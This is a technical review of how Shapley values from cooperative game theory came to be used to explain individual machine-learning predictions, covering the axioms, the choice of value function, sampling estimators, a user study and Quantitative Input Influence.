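# Shapley values for explaining machine-learning predictions: the methods and disputes of 2014 to 2020

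## The Shapley value and how a prediction becomes a game

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group earns among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players can form groups and each group can earn something. From about 2009, machine-learning researchers used the rule to explain predictions by treating a model's inputs as the players and its output as the earnings, so that each input receives a share of the output. Between 2014 and 2020 this became one of the standard ways to explain a single prediction, mainly through SHAP, a framework that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017.

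Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applicants. The model computes each score from facts about the applicant, called features, such as income, savings and age. An applicant with a low score may want to know how much her savings and her income each contributed to it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) calls this the attribution problem. A solution gives each feature one number, its attribution, which explains only this applicant's score, not the model in general.

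In a linear model with score $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_n x_n$, feature $i$ adds $\beta_i x_i$. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this product implicitly chooses a baseline. It compares the applicant with somebody whose value for that feature is zero, which is unrealistic for a feature such as age. Most models in use are also not linear. If savings raise the score only when income is low, no term in the formula belongs to savings alone, and some rule has to divide the joint effect between savings and income.

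### Players, coalitions and the formula

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that assigns a number $v(S)$ to every subset $S$ of the players, called a coalition. This number is what the members of $S$ earn without the other players. The empty coalition earns nothing, so $v(\emptyset)=0$. Chen and colleagues imagine a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every combination of employees and wants to pay each employee fairly.

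The natural measure of what player $i$ brings to a coalition $S$ is the marginal contribution, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. The trouble is that it depends on who is already there. Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time, credit each with the amount by which the total rises on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. With $P_i^{\pi}$ for the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, the permutation form of the Shapley value is

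$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right].$$

Take two players, A and B, with $v(A)=10$, $v(B)=20$ and $v(AB)=50$. If A arrives first, A gets 10 and B gets the remaining 40. If B arrives first, B gets 20 and A gets 30. The averages are 20 for A and 30 for B, which add up to 50.

With more players many orders give the same difference, because it matters only who came before $i$ and not in what sequence they came. Collecting those orders gives the subset form:

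$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \omega(|S|) \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad \omega(s) = \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}.$$

The sum runs over all coalitions $S$ without $i$, and the weight $\omega(|S|)$ is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. If $S$ has $s$ members, there are $s!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-s-1)!$ ways to arrange those after. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a game with three players. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 earn 7, 11 and 14. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} earn 18, 21 and 23, and all three together earn 25. Player 1 adds 7 when arriving first, 7 when joining only player 2, 7 when joining only player 3, and 2 when arriving last. Of the six possible orders, player 1 is first in two, joins only player 2 in one, joins only player 3 in one, and is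 last in two. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and player 1 receives 32/6, or about 5.3. The same calculation gives 50/6 to player 2 and 68/6 to player 3.

The number of coalitions doubles with each added player, so a game with 20 players has more than a million. This is why so much of the later literature is about approximating Shapley values.

### Why this rule and not another

One could divide 50 between A and B in endless ways. The case for Shapley's division rests on a short list of conditions, or axioms, that a fair rule should meet:

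- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the full group earns, $\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $i$ and $j$ receive the same share.
- Dummy (also "null player"): if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$, then $i$ receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the same players play two games $v$ and $w$, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two, $\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

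Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule satisfies these conditions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, he listed only three because he worded efficiency so that it covered the dummy axiom. In his version, if the players outside some coalition $T$ add nothing to any coalition they join, the members of $T$ share all of $v(T)$. A player who adds nothing can be included in such a $T$ or left out, and the total is the same either way, so that player's share must be zero.

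The proof of uniqueness starts with a game in which a coalition is worth a fixed amount $c$ if it contains every member of some group $R$, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $R$ are dummies and get zero. Those inside $R$ are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets $c/|R|$. Every game is a sum of games of this kind (some with negative $c$), so by additivity a player's share is the sum of their shares in those games. The game of A and B is the sum of three such games, which add 10 when A is present, 20 when B is present, and another 20 when both are. A therefore gets $10 + 20/2 = 20$, and B gets $20 + 20/2 = 30$. The Shapley value splits a joint effect equally among the players who produce it, and it treats interactions between features the same way.

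Additivity is the only one of the four properties that is not recognisable as an idea about fairness. It concerns the sum of two games, even if nobody ever plays them together. It is useful in machine learning because, as *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) notes, it makes the attributions of a linear ensemble, a weighted sum of several models, equal to the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. This convenience is a weaker argument for requiring additivity than fairness is for requiring the other three.

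The economist H. Peyton Young found a way around it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, the working paper that preceded his article of 1985, kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced dummy and additivity with a single condition, strong monotonicity. It compares a player's position in two games. If

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\ge\; w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S) \quad \text{for every } S,$$

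then $\phi_i(v) \ge \phi_i(w)$. In other words, a player who contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another should not receive less in it. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only efficient and symmetric rule with this property.

The dummy axiom follows easily. In a game where every coalition earns zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. A dummy player contributes nothing in any other game, just as in that one, and so must receive the same share. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, finds it surprising that additivity follows too. Young's proof requires only that a player's share depend on nothing but that player's own marginal contributions. Pintér, in *Regression games*, gives this condition a statistical reading that is much easier to ask of an explanation than additivity: a variable that performs better in one regression than in another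 should get a higher rating there.

### What a model does not supply

Both theorems start from an existing game, but models are, in the words of Chen and colleagues, "not coalitional games by default". A model is a function $f$ that takes a complete input and returns a number. For an applicant with features $x$, the output $f(x)$ can serve as the value of the full coalition, but this is only one of the $2^n$ values that the Shapley formula requires.

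It seems clear that the features should be the players and that a feature is present when the model receives its actual value. Absence is harder to define, because most models cannot run with a field such as income left blank. Someone must decide what output to assign when income is unknown. That decision defines the value function $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features present. The axioms do not determine $v$, since they apply to any choice of it, and researchers still dispute which to use.

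Three definitions dominate. Write $x$ for the explained input, $x_S$ for its values on the known features and $\bar S$ for the unknown ones. The simplest definition fills the gaps from one fixed reference input $x'$, the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \qquad \text{(baseline)}.$$

One can instead fill them many times, with values taken from a sample of real inputs (the background data), and average the outputs. The draws ignore what the known features are:

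$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \right] \qquad \text{(marginal)}.$$

Or one can draw the missing values only from cases that resemble the explained input on the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(X) \mid X_S = x_S \right] \qquad \text{(conditional)}.$$

None of these definitions gives the empty coalition a value of zero. With no features known, the baseline definition returns $f(x')$ and the other two return the average prediction. The Shapley formula uses only differences between coalition values, so this constant cancels. The attributions therefore add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the prediction and a reference value, instead of $f(x)$.

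A small example illustrates the three. Suppose the bank's score is income plus twice savings, both in thousands, and the background data are four past applicants with (income, savings) of (20, 0), (20, 10), (40, 10) and (40, 40). The person whose score is to be explained has an income of 40 and savings of 40, which gives a score of 120. The baseline is the first past applicant, (20, 0).

| Definition | $v(\emptyset)$ | $v$(income) | $v$(savings) | $v$(both) | Attribution to income | Attribution to savings |
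|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 40 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 80 |
| Marginal | 60 | 70 | 110 | 120 | 10 | 50 |
| Conditional | 60 | 90 | 120 | 120 | 15 | 45 |

In the column for income alone, the score is 40 when savings are set to zero, as they are for the baseline applicant. It is 70 when savings are set to 15, the average over all four applicants. The conditional definition uses 25, the average savings of the two applicants who earn 40, and this gives a score of 90. Under this definition, income gets credit for its association with savings as well as for its own term in the formula.

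Computing baseline attributions four times, once with each past applicant as the baseline, and averaging the results gives exactly the marginal attributions. For income the four numbers are 20, 20, 0 and 0. This equivalence holds in general, and it is one reason to prefer a sample to a single baseline, which can be arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which gender is coded 0 or 1 and the baseline is all zeros. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if men are coded 0 and −10 if they are coded 1, although the two versions of the model make identical predictions. Chen and colleagues also describe two cruder ways of sampling, which draw each missing feature separately, either uniformly from its range or from its own distribution. Both make the missing features independent of one another, whereas a marginal draw takes them all from the same record and so preserves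 the relations among them.

Many papers call marginal Shapley values "interventional", reasoning that one intervenes on the model's inputs. Others use the word for an intervention on the world. The two interventions differ whenever one feature influences another. Heskes and colleagues give the example of predicting bicycle rentals from season and temperature. Overwriting the season in the input file leaves the temperature entry unchanged, but a change in the season itself would also change the temperature. Their "causal Shapley values" use the second kind of intervention, so the unknown features follow their distribution after such a change in the world. Chen and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the first kind "marginal", as this report does from here on.

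A fourth approach avoids replacement values by training a separate model $f_S$ for each coalition, using only the features in $S$, and setting $v(S) = f_S(x_S)$. This requires up to $2^n$ models, and the attributions then reflect how the whole family of models behaves, although the applicant asked about only one of them.

The rule also entered statistics through refitting on subsets. The amount to divide was $R^2$, the proportion of the variance in an outcome that a regression accounts for. In 1980, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed adding the regressors one at a time and averaging each one's gain in explained variance over all orders. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* gives a formula for their method that has the same weights as Shapley's. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*,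 reached the same formula from game theory while looking for a way to compare correlated regressors. In both cases, a regressor's share measures its contribution to the regression's fit to a whole data set, not to the prediction for any one case.

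## 2008 to 2014: the first Shapley explanations of single predictions

In 2008 two groups of researchers published methods for explaining a single prediction of any kind of model. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko of the University of Ljubljana wrote one, and the other is in *Contact personalization using a score understanding method* (Lemaire, Féraud and Voisine, 2008). Both methods treat the model as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. To find what feature $i$ contributed, they hide its value, average the model's output over the values it could have had, and subtract that average from the original prediction:

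$$\phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_1, \dots, X_i, \dots, x_n) \right].$$

This method works for a model that adds up a separate term for each feature. In the bank example, it gives 10 to income and 50 to savings, the same as the marginal Shapley values.

Hiding features one at a time can fail when they interact, because it misses any feature for which another can stand in. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrate this in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* with logical OR, which returns 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both inputs are 1, hiding either one leaves the result certain to be 1, so each gets an attribution of zero. They use this example to argue that a method has to hide every subset of the features. In *Towards a Model Independent Method for Explaining Classification for Individual Instances* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2008),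 they had already tested Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method, found several shortcomings, and proposed a replacement based on interactions between features.

The Shapley value gives both inputs in the example equal credit. If a hidden input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then with both inputs hidden the output is 1 in three of the four possible cases, so the empty coalition is worth 3/4. Knowing either input makes the output certain, so every other coalition is worth 1. The first input to arrive therefore raises the value from 3/4 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input is first in half of the orders, so each gets half of 1/4, or 1/8.

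The same calculation for the other inputs shows a further difference between the two approaches:

| Explained input | Output minus average | One feature at a time | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/4 | 0 and 0 | 1/8 and 1/8 |
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1/2 and 0 | 3/8 and −1/8 |
| (0, 0) | −3/4 | −1/2 and −1/2 | −3/8 and −3/8 |

The Shapley attributions always add up to the change they are supposed to explain, while the one-at-a-time numbers do not in any of the rows. The 0 in the second row gets −1/8 because it lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2 in the half of the orders where it comes first. In the other half, the first input is already known to be 1, so the 0 makes no difference.

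Štrumbelj and Kononenko did not start from Shapley's formula. They started from interactions, and defined the interaction of a set of features as whatever the set contributes beyond the interactions of its smaller subsets:

$$I(S) = v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{W \subsetneq S} I(W), \qquad I(\emptyset) = 0.$$

For (1 OR 1) each input alone has an interaction of 1/4. Together they also contribute 1/4, so their joint interaction is −1/4. The method splits each interaction equally among its features, so each input receives $1/4 - 1/8 = 1/8$. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that this rule always gives the Shapley value. The uniqueness proof in the previous section uses the same construction. Later authors call the method IME, and *Feature construction using explanations of individual predictions* (2023) lists it under that name beside SHAP.

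The OR problem also arises with trained models. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2013, in print 2014), Štrumbelj and Kononenko use Monks1, a standard test problem in which the class is 1 if the first two features are equal or the fifth has the value 1. They explain an input that meets both conditions. Changing any single feature of this input leaves a neural network's prediction the same, so the methods of 2008 would give every feature zero, whereas the Shapley attributions reflect both conditions. The attributions also show that different models have learned different things. A naive Bayes classifier predicts the same class, but it treats the features as separate pieces of evidence and cannot learn that two of them have to be equal, so the first two features get zero and the fifth gets a large positive attribution.

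### Three definitions of a missing feature

The 3/4 in the OR example depends on treating 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is one of several ways to define the output when an input is unknown, and the Ljubljana group used three different definitions in five years.

*Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja, 2009) used the earliest method, the retraining approach of the previous section, which trains a separate model for each coalition. Its drawbacks are the number of models and the need for the original training data to produce an explanation. Štrumbelj and Kononenko add that such a method is no longer independent of the learning algorithm.

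In 2010 they kept the original model and averaged its output over every possible combination of values for the unknown features, with equal weight:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|A_{\bar S}|} \sum_{y \in A_{\bar S}} f(x_S, y),$$

where $A_{\bar S}$ is the set of all such combinations. Their reason was that they wanted no prior assumption about which values matter. Equal weights are an assumption too, though, and the attributions depend on it. Suppose that each input to the OR is 1 in 90% of real cases, independently of the other. The average output is then 0.99 instead of 0.75, and each input of (1, 1) receives 0.005 instead of 0.125. The model and the explained input are the same in both calculations. With uniform weights, a value that almost never occurs also counts for as much as the most common one.

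The 2014 article replaced the uniform weights with the distribution of the data. Štrumbelj and Kononenko adopt the conditional definition of the previous section, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. A page later they have to compute it. They note that the cost of doing so is exponential, and restrict themselves to distributions in which the features are independent of one another. For the claim that this restriction is enough they cite their own paper of 2011 on regression models. The value of a coalition, measured from the empty one, becomes

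$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{w} p(w) \left[ f(x_S, w_{\bar S}) - f(w) \right],$$

where $p(w)$ is the probability of the input $w$. The known features no longer have any influence on which replacement values are likely.

The two formulas agree if the features are independent, because knowing some of them does not change the distribution of the others. Otherwise, drawing $w$ from real records gives marginal Shapley values instead of the conditional ones the article defines. In the bank example, the definition gives income 15 and the computation gives it 10.

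One of the article's own examples shows the gap between the conditional definition and the formula that Štrumbelj and Kononenko computed. They built a data set with five features, in which the fourth is a copy of the first and the fifth a copy of the second, and explained the same input for two models. The neural network used both features in each pair, while an ensemble of decision trees used only one, and the attributions differed accordingly. The conditional definition could not have produced that difference. Knowing a feature means also knowing its copy, so the two are interchangeable in every coalition, and the symmetry axiom requires equal attributions for them even if the model ignores one. Štrumbelj and Kononenko present the difference between the models as a success because the explanation reveals what each model has learned, but that success is due to the formula they computed.

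*Explanation and Reliability of Individual Predictions* (Kononenko, Štrumbelj and colleagues, 2013), an overview of the Ljubljana group's work, also defines the value function by a conditional expectation and states explicitly that the approximation assumes mutually independent features. It describes one type of model that does not need this assumption, a neural network whose hidden units are Gaussian densities. Removing a feature from a Gaussian means deleting its entry from the mean and its row and column from the covariance matrix. Bayes' rule then gives the exact class probabilities given only the known features. These probabilities are the conditional expectation of the full output under the network's own estimate of the data distribution, so conditional values were available for this type of model without retraining. For all other models, the group relied on independence. The 2010 definition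 needed no separate independence assumption, because giving all combinations equal weight makes the features independent by construction.

### Sampling orders and inputs together

An exact attribution requires an average over all $n!$ orders of the features and, within each order, over all possible replacement inputs. Game theorists already had a way to estimate the average over orders. Castro, Gómez and Tejada (2009), in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling*, estimate the Shapley value of a cooperative game by drawing orders at random and averaging the marginal contributions. The Shapley-value software library shapiq still includes the method.

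Permutation sampling is efficient if one can look up what a coalition earns. For a model, each $v(S)$ is itself an average over a very large number of inputs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko solved this in 2010 by drawing an order and a replacement input in the same step, so that they never compute $v(S)$ at all. To estimate the attribution of feature $i$ for the explained input $x$:

1. Choose the number of samples $m$ and set a running total to zero.
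2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Draw a random input $w$, from the uniform distribution in the 2010 version and from the data distribution in that of 2014.
4. Build a first mixed input. It has the values of $x$ for feature $i$ and for all features that precede $i$ in the order, and the values of $w$ for the rest.
5. Build a second mixed input that is the same except that feature $i$ also has its value from $w$.
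6. Run the model on both, subtract the second output from the first, and add the difference to the total.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until there are $m$ differences, then divide the total by $m$.

In the OR example, the algorithm can draw two orders and four inputs $w$, which makes eight equally likely pairs. If the second feature comes first in the order, both mixed inputs contain its 1, so both outputs are 1 and the difference is 0. If the first feature comes first, the first mixed input always gives 1, and the second gives 0 only when $w$ is (0, 0). So one pair in eight gives a difference of 1 and the other seven give 0, and the average is exactly 1/8.

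The same argument applies in general. For a fixed order, the expected output on the first mixed input is the value of the coalition of $i$ and its predecessors, and the expected output on the second is the value of the predecessors alone. The expected difference is therefore the marginal contribution of $i$ in that order, and averaging over random orders gives the Shapley value. So the estimate is unbiased for any $m$, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average.

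The two mixed inputs differ only in feature $i$, so if that feature is a dummy, the difference in predictions is always zero and a single sample gives the correct attribution. The other attributions contain random error. Štrumbelj and Kononenko sample each feature separately, so their estimates add up only approximately to the difference between the prediction and the average. Castro, Gómez and Tejada's method uses each sampled order to compute the marginal contributions of all players, so the contributions always add up to what the full group earns.

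How many samples are enough depends on the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of the individual differences. By the central limit theorem the estimate is approximately normal with variance $\sigma_i^2/m$. To keep the error below $e$ with a given probability one needs

$$m = \frac{z^2 \sigma_i^2}{e^2}$$

samples, where $z$ is the corresponding value of the normal distribution, about 2.58 for 99%. If the model outputs a probability, each difference lies between −1 and 1 and the variance cannot exceed 1. For an error below 0.01 with 99% probability, Štrumbelj and Kononenko arrive at approximately 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case. Each sample takes two runs of the model, so a model with ten features would need 1.3 million. The number per feature does not depend on how many features there are, but it rises a hundredfold if one wants ten times the precision. *Shapley Values* (2025) still uses approximate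 normality to work out minimum sample sizes for methods of this family.

Most cases need far fewer samples than the worst case. For (1 OR 1) the variance is 7/64, which reduces the number of samples needed to about 7,300. Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured the variances for eight types of classifier on 23 data sets. The largest for any single feature was 0.44, on an artificial chessboard pattern, and most of the real data sets stayed below 0.25. They could compute exact attributions for the artificial data sets and compare the estimates with them. About a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error, and with more than 10,000 all the estimates were very close to the exact values. Models that had learned little needed the fewest samples, because their outputs hardly vary. One example was a naive Bayes classifier that did no better than always guessing the most common class.

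On a laptop with a 2 GHz processor, explanations at the 0.01 error level were almost instant for data sets with few features. For larger data sets they took less than a minute, apart from a few cases with slow models. But on Arrhythmia, a medical data set with 279 features, a single explanation of a boosted naive Bayes model took more than an hour. The total time is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the time for one prediction, which usually also grows with the number of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features. They also doubted that anyone could make sense of an explanation with a hundred numbers. That is a fair point, but it does not help someone who wants to know the five most important features of such a model.

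The 2014 article made the sampling more efficient in two ways. Adaptive sampling first draws a minimum number of samples for every feature to estimate its variance. It then gives each further sample to the feature whose expected error will fall the most. For squared error this means choosing the feature with the largest

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i} - \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m_i + 1},$$

where $m_i$ is the number of samples it has had so far. A feature with four times the variance of another ends up with about twice as many samples, and a dummy feature gets none beyond the minimum. Quasi-random sampling replaces the random draws with a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the space more evenly than chance would.

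Štrumbelj and Kononenko compared all four combinations across their models and data sets. Adaptive and quasi-random sampling both reduced the error for a given number of samples, adaptive sampling by much more, and using them together worked best. With adaptive sampling, they could explain predictions in real time for a few dozen features, but not for the hundreds in the Arrhythmia data set. The sampling schemes introduced with and after SHAP in 2017 were designed to reduce the computation further.

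### The experiment with 122 students

None of this shows that the attributions help anyone. In 2010 Štrumbelj and Kononenko showed oncologists an explanation of a model that predicts whether breast cancer will return. They reported that the oncologists found it "very useful", but didn't describe a test. For the 2014 article, they ran a controlled experiment with 122 computer science students.

Each student had to work out from examples how a model behaves. A task gave seven inputs with the model's outputs and four more inputs whose outputs the student had to predict, each with three features. Students worked with pencil and paper and had at most eight minutes per task. In one task, the features were a cricket's body length, the humidity and the temperature, and the output was the number of chirps per minute, which is a linear function of temperature alone. In the other, the output was the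 percentage of insects killed by an insecticide, which depended on the type and amount of insecticide but not on the temperature. The students did not know these relationships in advance.

All students did one round without explanations and then one in which the seven examples came with an attribution for each feature. In the same-task design, 56 first-year students worked on the same task in both rounds. In the different-task design, 52 first-years (group A) and 14 fourth-years with experience in data mining (group B) got one task without explanations and then the other task with them. Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors, so that a lower rank means a better prediction:

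| Students | Task | Average rank without explanations | Average rank with explanations | Group size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably same-task | Crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 28 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Probably same-task | Insecticides | 29.50 | 26.50 | 28 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Different-task, A | Crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 26 | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Different-task, A | Insecticides | 28.25 | 23.75 | 26 | 0.015 |
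| Different-task, B | Crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 7 | 0.049 |
| Different-task, B | Insecticides | 8.30 | 5.70 | 7 | 0.012 |

The article also assigns the first two rows to the different-task design, which is probably a misprint. That design had only groups A and B, which have their own rows. The two groups of 28 add up to 56, the number of students in the same-task design, which would otherwise be missing from the table.

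Predictions were better with explanations in all six rows, but the p-values overstate how certain this result is. If the first row belongs to the same-task design, its test compares each student with herself. For 28 students, such a test cannot give a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻⁹, even if every student improved. The reported value is millions of times smaller, probably because Štrumbelj and Kononenko counted each student's four predictions as separate observations, although predictions by the same person are not independent. With seven fourth-years per condition, a p-value of 0.049 is also weak evidence at best.

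Practice is another possible cause. Students in the same-task design saw the same examples twice and could have improved without any help. The different-task design removes this advantage, but the explanations always came in the second round, when the students already knew what kind of exercise to expect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko considered a practice effect unlikely because the tasks were simple and short. A group that did both rounds without explanations would have shown whether students improved through practice alone.

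The attributions probably helped by showing students which features they could ignore. On the cricket task, length and humidity have an attribution of zero in all seven examples, and the attribution to temperature is always the number of chirps minus 112. A student who notices the zeros can ignore those two columns and look for a linear relationship between temperature and chirps. On the insecticide task, only the temperature column is all zeros, and the attribution to a given type changes between examples (−31 and −25 for type A), so the student still has to combine two features. The improvement among first-years was smaller on this task.

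So feature attributions probably help people see which of three features matter and predict a simple model's output. The experiment provides no evidence for Shapley's rule in particular, because no group received a different kind of explanation. The cricket model is linear, so the one-at-a-time methods of 2008 would have produced the same numbers for it. The students also didn't have to deal with dozens of features or decide whether to trust a prediction. Later user studies came closer to testing both.

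## 2015 to 2016: measuring influence by randomising inputs

A group at Carnegie Mellon University turned to the Shapley value out of concern about discrimination. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) discuss decisions that companies and public bodies leave to algorithms, such as who gets credit or whom the police visit. They want the people affected to receive a transparency report stating how much each input influenced the decision. Such a report could expose discrimination, reveal an error in someone's record, or show a person what to change. The paper does not cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, although its formula for individuals is nearly the same as theirs.

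Its main example is a moving company that uses a classifier to choose whom to hire. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Because the two are correlated, the company will hire fewer women whichever of them the classifier uses. Which one it uses matters in US law, where an employer might defend selection by lifting ability as a business necessity. An experiment can show which input is responsible, while a correlation between gender and hiring cannot. Suppose the classifier approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces the gender entry of every woman with a random value, and the number approved stays the same. When she does this with lifting ability instead, the hiring of women rises by 20%. She concludes that lifting ability, not gender, is reducing the number of women hired.

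### The measure of 2015

A year earlier, two of the three researchers had helped to develop a measure that needs no such experiment. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, use only a data set $B$ of inputs that a classifier $c$ has already labelled 0 or 1. For each feature $i$, they look for inputs that differ in nothing but $i$ and count how often the labels differ too:

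$$\chi_i = \sum_{a \in B} \; \sum_{b:\,(a_{-i},\,b) \in B} \left| c(a_{-i}, b) - c(a) \right|,$$

where $(a_{-i}, b)$ is the input $a$ with feature $i$ changed to $b$.

They derived this measure from axioms, but could not use additivity. Their symmetry axiom also covers the values of a feature, so swapping the labels "male" and "female" must not change any influence. If two classifiers each give label 1 to exactly one profile, and those profiles differ only in gender, then gender must have the same influence on both classifiers. The sum of the two classifiers does not depend on gender, so gender has no influence on it. Under additivity, the two equal influences would have to add up to zero, so both would be zero. The same argument works for every feature, and every classifier is a sum of such simple ones, so no feature would ever have any influence. Datta, Datta and colleagues therefore replaced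 additivity with a weaker condition, under which influence adds up over separate batches of inputs with the same label.

They tested a version of the measure on Google's advertising, using 1,200 simulated browsers with different settings for gender, age and language. Among the 55 ads they analysed, the highest influence of any setting was 0.167, for language, on a Spanish-language ad that Google showed only to browsers set to Spanish. The average influence of language was 0.033. These results are sensible, but the experiment was designed to include all 12 combinations of settings, whereas ordinary data may contain no two people who differ in only one feature, as the paper concedes. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reports that in a set of 12,156 photographs of faces, no two differed in only one pixel, so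 the 2015 measure gave every pixel an influence of zero.

### Randomising one input

Quantitative Input Influence (QII), the method of 2016, creates the missing comparisons by running the classifier on altered inputs. It therefore requires access to the classifier as well as a data set. The user first chooses a quantity of interest $Q$, which is some number that describes how the classifier behaves. Let $X$ be a person drawn at random from the data and $U$ a second person drawn independently. The unary QII of input $i$ is the change in $Q$ when everyone's value for $i$ comes from $U$ instead:

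$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i).$$

The same formula covers individuals, groups and differences between groups, depending on $Q$. If $c$ is 1 for a positive decision and 0 otherwise, the main choices are:

| Subject | Quantity of interest |
|---|---|
| An individual $x$ | $\mathbb{E}[c(\cdot) \mid X = x]$ |
| A group $Y$ | $\mathbb{E}[c(\cdot) \mid X \in Y]$ |
| The disparity between $Y$ and everyone else | $\lvert \mathbb{E}[c(\cdot) \mid X \in Y] - \mathbb{E}[c(\cdot) \mid X \notin Y] \rvert$ |

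In the moving-company example, $Q$ is the approval rate for women. Gender has zero influence, and lifting ability has negative influence because women's actual lifting scores reduce their approval rate. The third quantity is related to the "80% rule" in US employment, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others. Datta, Sen and Zick use the difference between the rates because the ratio is unstable when both are low.

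For an individual, unary QII is $c(x) - \mathbb{E}[c(x_{-i}U_i)]$, which is the one-at-a-time formula of 2008. A variant measures the probability that randomising $i$ changes the decision the person received. Randomising an input breaks its correlation with the others. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which applies the method to film recommendations, therefore describes QII as capturing the explicit use of a feature and not its use through correlated ones. Datta, Sen and Zick call their measures causal for this reason, and others discussed that claim in 2019 and 2020.

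### Randomising sets of inputs

The one-at-a-time formula has the same weakness here as in the OR example. Consider a classifier that approves only people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either feature alone leaves the decision negative, so both features have zero influence. This is common in practice. When Datta, Sen and Zick trained a classifier on the adult data set, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, every input had zero influence for more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated.

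They therefore randomise sets of inputs as well. Set QII is the change in $Q$ when all the features in $S$ take their values from $U$, and marginal QII is what randomising $i$ adds once $S$ is random:

$$\iota(S) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-S}U_S), \qquad \iota(i, S) = \iota(S \cup \{i\}) - \iota(S).$$

"Marginal" here refers to the marginal contribution, not to marginal Shapley values. Suppose half of the population is old and half has a high income, independently of each other. Randomising both features of the young person with a low income raises the probability of a positive decision from 0 to 1/4. Averaging over the two orders attributes half of this change, or 1/8, to each feature, as in the OR example.

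This average is the Shapley value of the game $\iota(S)$. The game runs in the opposite direction from the $v(S)$ of the earlier sections, since $S$ now contains the features that are random, not the known ones. For an individual, the two are related by

$$\iota(S) = f(x) - v(N \setminus S).$$

Feature $i$ then adds $v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\}))$ to the randomised set $S$, which is also what it adds when it joins the features that are still known. Randomising the features in one order is therefore equivalent to revealing them in the reverse order. Because the Shapley value averages over all orders, it is the same in both games.

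### The choice of the Shapley value

Datta, Sen and Zick base their justification on the theory of voting power, in which a voter's power is the ability to change the result. This does not always match the number of votes the voter holds. They point out that swing states such as Pennsylvania and Ohio tend to have more power over US presidential elections than California or Texas, which have more electors. Likewise, an input to a classifier can matter a great deal in combination with some inputs and not at all with others.

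Datta, Sen and Zick accept symmetry, dummy and efficiency as natural requirements. Efficiency means that the influences on a person's decision add up to the probability that a random person would receive a different one, so there is little influence to divide if nearly everyone gets the same decision as that person. But they write that additivity "makes little intuitive sense" for QII. It implies that multiplying $Q$ by a constant multiplies every influence by that constant, which they find difficult to justify. They prefer Young's strong monotonicity. Under this requirement, if gender had a consistently higher effect on one loan application than on another, it should have a higher number in the first application's transparency report.

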